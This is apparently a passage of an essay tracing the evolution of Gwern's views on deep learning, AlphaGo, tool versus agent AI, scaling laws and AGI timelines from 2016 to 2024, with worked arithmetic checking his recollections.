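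Gwern was more excited in the 2017 review and chose AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without any human games, as the year's biggest breakthrough. In Zero, tree search improves on the network's suggested moves, the network trains to imitate the improved moves, and the cycle repeats. Gwern found it "deeply humbling" that such a simple method could overtake two thousand years of human study. In an aside, Gwern asked readers to suppose that deep learning does eventually lead to a Singularity, and then asked, "how would it look any different than it does now?" But 2017 might have looked the same whether deep learning was leading to a Singularity or about to stall.

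Gwern's later remarks about AlphaGo seem to conflict:

| When | Remark |
|---|---|
| 2018 | "no one paying attention was really surprised" |
| 2019 draft | The speed of the advance was amazing |
| 2024 | People "over-updated on AlphaGo" |

They mostly fit together. In *2018 News*, Gwern means that people expected a computer to master Go eventually, and says in the same passage that they were surprised to see it happen about ten years early. The 2019 remark is about the same surprise. Gwern recalls that people had expected a program to beat a professional within a few years and the world champion perhaps a decade or two later, and then both happened within months. (Forecasts had varied. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program CrazyStone, had suggested another ten years, but others thought that too pessimistic.)

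In 2024 Gwern told Patel that big reinforcement learning projects later fizzled outside simulated games, which suggested that "maybe we kinda overshot" in judging what AlphaGo implied for everything else. That "we" includes Gwern, whose 2017 aside about the Singularity may be an example of overshooting. The 2018 wording is still too strong, because an event that arrives ten years early surprises even people who expected it.

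### Tool AI and architecture search

Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* shows how central reinforcement learning had become to his thinking. It responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a "tool AI" would calculate the best route and display it, and people would decide whether to take it, whereas an "agent AI" would act by itself. Karnofsky thought tools could be nearly as useful as agents and much safer.

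Gwern's first objection is economic. Suppose half the time a trading program takes is spent waiting for a person to approve each trade. Even an infinitely fast computer could then only double the program's speed, so a rival that removes the person has a large advantage. People also get worse at checking a system as they come to rely on it.

The second objection is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because learning itself involves choices. A network can choose which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem, which examples to study and what new data to collect. A system that learns to make these choices well will need less data and computing, or get better answers. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and behave like a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough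 experience to learn when acting doesn't help, and getting that experience may take a lot of resources.

In one of Gwern's examples, AlphaGo was a tool when it only predicted human moves, and playing against itself took it from professional to superhuman level. Some LessWrong commenters gave self-play less credit, noting that even without its value network, the only part of the final system that depended on self-play, AlphaGo still beat every other Go program. AlphaGo Zero supported Gwern's view more clearly because it learned without human games.

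Gwern has revised the essay repeatedly, and it now cites work from as late as 2022. In today's version, Gwern also calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". This is closer to what Gwern told Patel in 2024, that a network should first learn from large amounts of data and then get a little reinforcement learning as "the cherry on the cake". The qualification is important because it means a system can get most of its intelligence from plain prediction before it acts at all.

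The essay also covers architecture search, in which one program designs neural networks, tests them and uses the results to design better ones. Gwern imagined a service where customers would upload data and a measure of success. A network running on a large cluster of GPUs would then design the best network for the job, drawing on what it had learned from earlier customers. In the 2016 review, Gwern called the first papers on architecture search "particularly surprising", because earlier work had suggested it was years away.

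Gwern took this back in 2022. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he recalls having been very interested in architecture search as a way to turn computing power into better performance without human experts, but says it turned out to be "just a waste of compute" compared with making a standard network bigger. In 2016, then, he already believed that computing power could replace human insight, but he hoped to use a good deal of it to find better designs. This is close to Legg's argument that faster computers help people search for algorithms. Gwern also expected larger networks, but he had not yet concluded that making them larger was the better use of computing power.

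### The shrinking timeline

Gwern told Patel that between about 2005 and 2010 he had thought AGI would arrive "well past like 2050". He thought he might live to see it but was not very confident. After DanNet and AlexNet, his estimate "just kept dropping at a rate of like 2 years per year".

The phrase has two possible meanings. The expected date might have moved two years earlier each year. Alternatively, the time remaining might have shrunk by two years each year, and since one of those years passes anyway, the date would have moved by only one. Gwern gave no starting date, so the table assumes 2055 as the estimate in 2012:

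| Year of estimate | AGI date if the date moves by two years | AGI date if the time remaining shrinks by two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2055 | 2055 |
| 2019 | 2041 | 2048 |
| 2024 | 2031 | 2043 |

In the same interview, Gwern called 2028 a good starting point for personal planning. The first reading gives a date within three years of 2028, while the second is fifteen years off. The second reading would give 2028 only if Gwern had started from 2040, which contradicts "well past like 2050". The first reading is therefore more likely, though it also fits only if Gwern started from a date just after 2050. Starting from 2065, it would give 2041.

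This is a rough check at best, because Gwern offered 2028 as a date to plan around, which may not have been the date he thought most likely. He also remembered sometimes thinking he had overshot, so his estimate probably didn't fall every year.

Gwern's overviews of AI in his 2015, 2016 and 2017 reviews give no year for AGI, only dated predictions about much smaller developments. For example, at the end of 2016 he expected more work in 2017 on systems that plan ahead, and a year later he reported that it had happened. If his AGI estimate started at 2055, it was still more than twenty years away on either reading of the recollection when GPT-2 appeared in February 2019.

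## Gwern's view in 2018, and a later explanation of the earlier doubt

*2018 News*, Gwern's review of the year, is the best record of his position just before OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. He finished or edited it in late January at the earliest, since he remarks in it that he "just needed more patience" with DeepMind's StarCraft project, and DeepMind first showed its StarCraft program that month.

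### Under a second of thought

Gwern mainly reported that deep learning had reached language. He credited new designs and more computing power with producing "ever larger NNs" (neural networks) that beat the standard tests. His list of the year's papers includes BERT, a Google program trained to guess hidden words in text. He also admired OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2. He called its play human-level, though at that stage it could beat amateurs but had lost both its matches against professionals.

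He also thought Moravec's paradox, the old observation that perception and movement are harder for computers than chess or logic, was becoming less true. By 2018 programs could generate photorealistic faces and realistic voices, and robots needed less practice to learn a movement. Gwern thought these advances would help with reasoning too. A program that reasons with symbols can't do much with the symbol CAT if it can't get from a photograph of a cat to that symbol. Neural networks could now turn the photograph into a list of numbers that represents what is in it.

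He described the field's progress with the rule of thumb that deep learning can do anything that takes a person less than a second of thought. He attributed this to Yann LeCun of Facebook, adding "I think". He may have been thinking of Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, who published a very similar rule in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. Ng wrote more cautiously that AI could probably automate such tasks now or soon.

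Gwern expected the one-second limit to "gradually expand" as networks grew and researchers improved their designs, training methods and data. Older symbolic programs already beat people at some tasks that need much longer thought, so he saw a "pincer movement" closing on human abilities from both ends. AlphaGo had already combined the two approaches by using neural networks with tree search. This was a modest belief in scaling. Gwern gave no estimate of how fast the limit would move and no date for AGI.

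Self-driving cars were "the biggest disappointment, by far", even though driving consists largely of split-second judgements and so should suit the rule. Waymo, Google's sister company, had promised a full public launch. In March an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after Uber had disabled its emergency braking. Gwern thought the death was not evidence about the best cars. He found it harder to explain why Waymo's launch in December changed almost nothing. One possible explanation is that the rule doesn't account for reliability. A program that is right 99% of the time is useful for labelling photographs but far too unreliable for driving.

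### The paper Gwern's newsletters left out

Baidu's researchers had by then measured how much networks gain from more data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, error followed a power law, which means that each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, doubling the data cuts the error by 7%, and a thousand times as much data halves it:

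1000^(−0.1) ≈ 0.50

Gwern's own reviews had not included an estimate of this kind. In 2024 he told Patel that the paper "should have been the most important paper of the year". He thought people had been too busy discussing Transformers (the network design behind the GPT programs) or AlphaZero (a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess).

Baidu's paper is also missing from the AI links in Gwern's newsletters. *December 2017 News* (2017), which covers the month when the paper appeared, lists AlphaZero first. The paper isn't in *February 2018 News* (2018) or *March 2018 News* (2018) either, or in the annual reviews of 2017 and 2018. Gwern chose what to list, so he may have read it and left it out, but he can't have thought it was the most important paper of the year. Other people did notice it, and *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), a blog post from March, called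 it "a really wonderful study with far-reaching implications".

Gwern was following large experiments in other ways. *2017 News* lists a project that trained image networks on more than 500 million pictures. In the December issue he noted that a cluster of 64 of Google's new AI chips could do 11,500 trillion operations per second, compared with about 13 trillion for a good gaming GPU. But in February 2018, when he linked to *One Big Net for Everything* by the connectionist Jürgen Schmidhuber, he wondered whether it was "still just proposals".

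### Faster computers and expert systems

In 2018 Gwern also reviewed Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the Strategic Computing programme, in *ARPA and SCI*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the programme from 1983 to 1993. It planned to fund faster chips and parallel computers, which would run expert systems that steered vehicles and assisted pilots.

The planners believed that weak computers had held expert systems back. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA promised systems with 30,000 rules that would apply 12,000 per second.

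The hardware arrived, but it didn't help expert systems much because people still had to write the rules. Writing 475 rules for the medical program MYCIN had taken 20 person-years. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years. Gwern adds that the possible combinations of rules multiplied too quickly and that the systems handled images and sound poorly. DARPA's experimental vehicle lost the edge of the road when the sun was low or trees cast shadows.

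Gwern concluded that an agency can rarely force a technology to work before it is ready, and does better to "surf" by spotting fields that are about to succeed and funding what they lack. Some of the money did pay off. Parallel computing flourished, and the failed vehicles led to a later DARPA robot race. Gwern thinks Waymo would not exist without that race.

Gwern thought AI in the 1980s lacked both enough computing power and methods that could make use of it. This history therefore supports his original objection to Moravec less than it seems to, even though computers became far more powerful and the right program did not appear. Somebody who puts compute first would have used the new machines for trial runs of learning systems, whereas DARPA wanted them to run hand-written rules. The machines were also slow by Moravec's standards, since DARPA's 1992 target of a billion operations per second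 was, by his estimate, only enough for a retina.

In the same review, Gwern praises deep learning because it "can soak up indefinite amounts of computing power & data". That passage cites his 2020 essay on GPT-3, so he has edited it since writing the review, and it is poor evidence of how strongly he believed in scaling in 2018.

### Why connectionism looked useless

A year later, in the draft for the 2019 newsletter, Gwern tried to explain why he and nearly everyone else had ignored connectionism. The draft survives as a repost, so the published wording may have been different. Gwern builds on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's name for a pattern in AI research: general methods that use a lot of computing eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. The argument goes like this:

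1. When computers are weak and data is scarce, researchers get the best results by building in what they already know about a problem.
2. General learning methods get no such help and do worst. Nobody can see that they would gain the most from more computing power, because nobody can afford to run them at that size.
3. Poor results cost these methods funding and researchers, which keeps the results poor.
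4. An impressive success on a supercomputer would break the cycle. But researchers can find the right techniques only through many failed runs, and nobody will lend them a supercomputer for those without a success to point to.
5. Computing keeps getting cheaper until one GPU is enough for all the failures. Progress then looks sudden.

An invented example shows how long this could take. Suppose a general method starts with twice the error of a hand-tuned rival. Each doubling of computing power cuts its error by 6.7% and the rival's by 3.4%. The ratio between them after 20 doublings is:

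2 × (0.933 ÷ 0.966)^20 ≈ 1

So the general method catches up only when computers are a million times as powerful, which takes 30 years if power doubles every 18 months. A researcher who stopped after three doublings would still find the general method making 80% more errors.

Gwern gives a historical example in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Around 1981, Peter Norvig, who later became a research director at Google, was a graduate student at Berkeley and heard Geoffrey Hinton talk about neural networks. Norvig and some fellow students built one that learned a toy problem. They then ran it on a real problem for about two days without success, and went back to knowledge-based systems. Gwern estimates that a 2020 GPU would do those two days of calculation in less than a thousandth of a second.

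### Testing the explanation

Gwern writes in the draft that he is usually good at believing trends on graphs, but he "can't remember any performance graphs for connectionism", and he asks which graph he should have believed. Moravec's graphs plotted computing power per dollar, and a sceptic could accept them without expecting AI. In the 2020 essay Gwern cites language studies from 2001 and 2007 in which more data changed which method performed best, but neither used deep networks. A careful observer before 2012 could have learned from them that data often beats clever design, which might have justified a small bet on neural networks, but hardly more. Baidu's December 2017 paper contained the kind of graph that had been missing.

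Gwern also claims that "there is no alternate history" in which connectionism wins in the 1970s and deep learning arrives decades early. He argues that inventing convolutions or the standard training method sooner would have made little difference without the computing power. Residual networks, for instance, had a forerunner in 1988 that worked only at a scale too small to matter.

Rough arithmetic supports his view of the 1970s. The table shows how long the fastest computer of each year would have taken to do the training calculations for AlexNet and GPT-3 if it had run at full speed throughout. The AlexNet figures are based on six days of training on two GPUs, also at full speed.

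| Year | Operations per second | AlexNet | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 160 million | 330 years | 60 million years |
| 1999 | 2 trillion | 10 days | 5,000 years |
| 2010 | 2 quadrillion | 15 minutes | 5 years |

The 1990s are less clear. By 1999 a supercomputer could have trained AlexNet in ten days, although nobody had yet collected the 1.2 million labelled photographs needed to train it. A thousand failed runs of that size would have taken 27 years, which supports Gwern's fourth step. But many of the failed runs could have been smaller.

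Gwern wrote in 2020 that the supercomputers of 1999 could have shown "far more impressive levels of intelligence" and that "no one was trying". If so, a determined funder could have brought deep learning forward by several years, and the trap was not quite as inescapable as the draft suggests. But he overstated this when he added that GPT-3 "could have been done decades ago" with the world's computing resources, because even a hundred of the best machines of 1999 would have needed 50 years to train it.

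The explanation is also too lenient on the sceptics. It shows why connectionists had no proof, but the lack of proof either way was only a reason to doubt Moravec's forecast, and Gwern had found it ludicrous. The draft names Moravec and Schmidhuber as people who got it right. Perhaps they were lucky, since some of the many bold forecasts about AI were bound to come true. Gwern asks "Were we wrong, or just unlucky?" and leaves the question open.

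A more serious problem is that supporters of any failing method can say it only needs more computing power. DARPA's planners said so about expert systems, and they were wrong. Gwern's five steps would not have helped anyone in 1990 tell neural networks from methods that really were useless. Running the rival methods at several affordable sizes would have helped more, because it would have shown how quickly each one improved. In the invented example, the general method's disadvantage shrinks by about 3.4% with every doubling, which a patient researcher could have measured.

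In 2020 Gwern was shocked by how "easily predicted" deep learning's success had been for anyone who "listened to the right people". In 2024 he partly blamed research papers for his earlier faith in algorithms, because they present discoveries as the product of insight and leave out the trial and error.

### Algorithms still matter

Recent evidence suggests that algorithms matter more than that. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what AI models can do. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, at most about 300 times as many as GPT-3 took.

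So the younger Gwern was right that better algorithms are essential. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits Legg's view that compute helps researchers find better algorithms.

The two are also hard to separate. Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered the error curve without making it steeper. If that always held, the design that won a small test would also win a large one, and Gwern's trap could never cause researchers to miss a better network. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found an important exception in the switch from recurrent networks to Transformers. That switch accounts for most of the efficiency gain they could explain between 2012 and 2023, and its benefit grows with compute. A small experiment would therefore have understated its benefit, as Gwern's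 explanation predicts.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 added

GPT-2 is a Transformer that OpenAI trained to predict the next word on web pages. Gwern told Patel that he had a "holy shit!" moment when he read that it could summarise a text with the right prompt, although nobody had trained it to. By *March 2019 News* (2019), he had retrained a small version to write poetry.

He remembered being impressed by GPT-1 as well, because of its "sentiment neuron", a single unit that had learned by itself to track whether a text was favourable. But the sentiment neuron was in a different system, a recurrent network that OpenAI reported in 2017. OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018. The AI links in the 2018 review and in *December 2018 News* (2018) include BERT but not GPT-1.

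Gwern's language changed clearly after GPT-2. In *2019 News*, Gwern called scaling the theme of the year and wrote that the "strong connectionist thesis" looked more correct every year. According to this thesis, people can reach AGI by training "an extremely large number of relatively simple units" for a long time on a wide variety of tasks. The network would develop its own ways of reasoning and learning, so nobody would have to build in special modules for logic or invent a new kind of computer.

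In 2018 Gwern expected bigger networks to take over slightly longer tasks, with symbolic methods still useful for the longest ones. A year later he thought networks could do without symbolic methods, and said outright that this could lead to AGI. Self-driving cars were still "a bitter mystery" to him.

Even then he expected the gains from size to run out fairly soon. GPT-3 came out in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Gwern had expected about 100 billion, and other companies' large language models had led him to think the returns to size were already diminishing. Instead, GPT-3's performance followed the predicted curve, and the model could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

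Gwern calculated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's prediction error, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he used different units for the two figures. In the same units, the error fell from 2.3 to 1.73, or by about a quarter. The few-shot results impressed him more. In 2024 he called GPT-3 "the crucial test", because a disappointing result from such a large increase in size would have counted heavily against scaling. After seeing GPT-3, he wrote of the early believers in scaling, "I was wrong and they were right".
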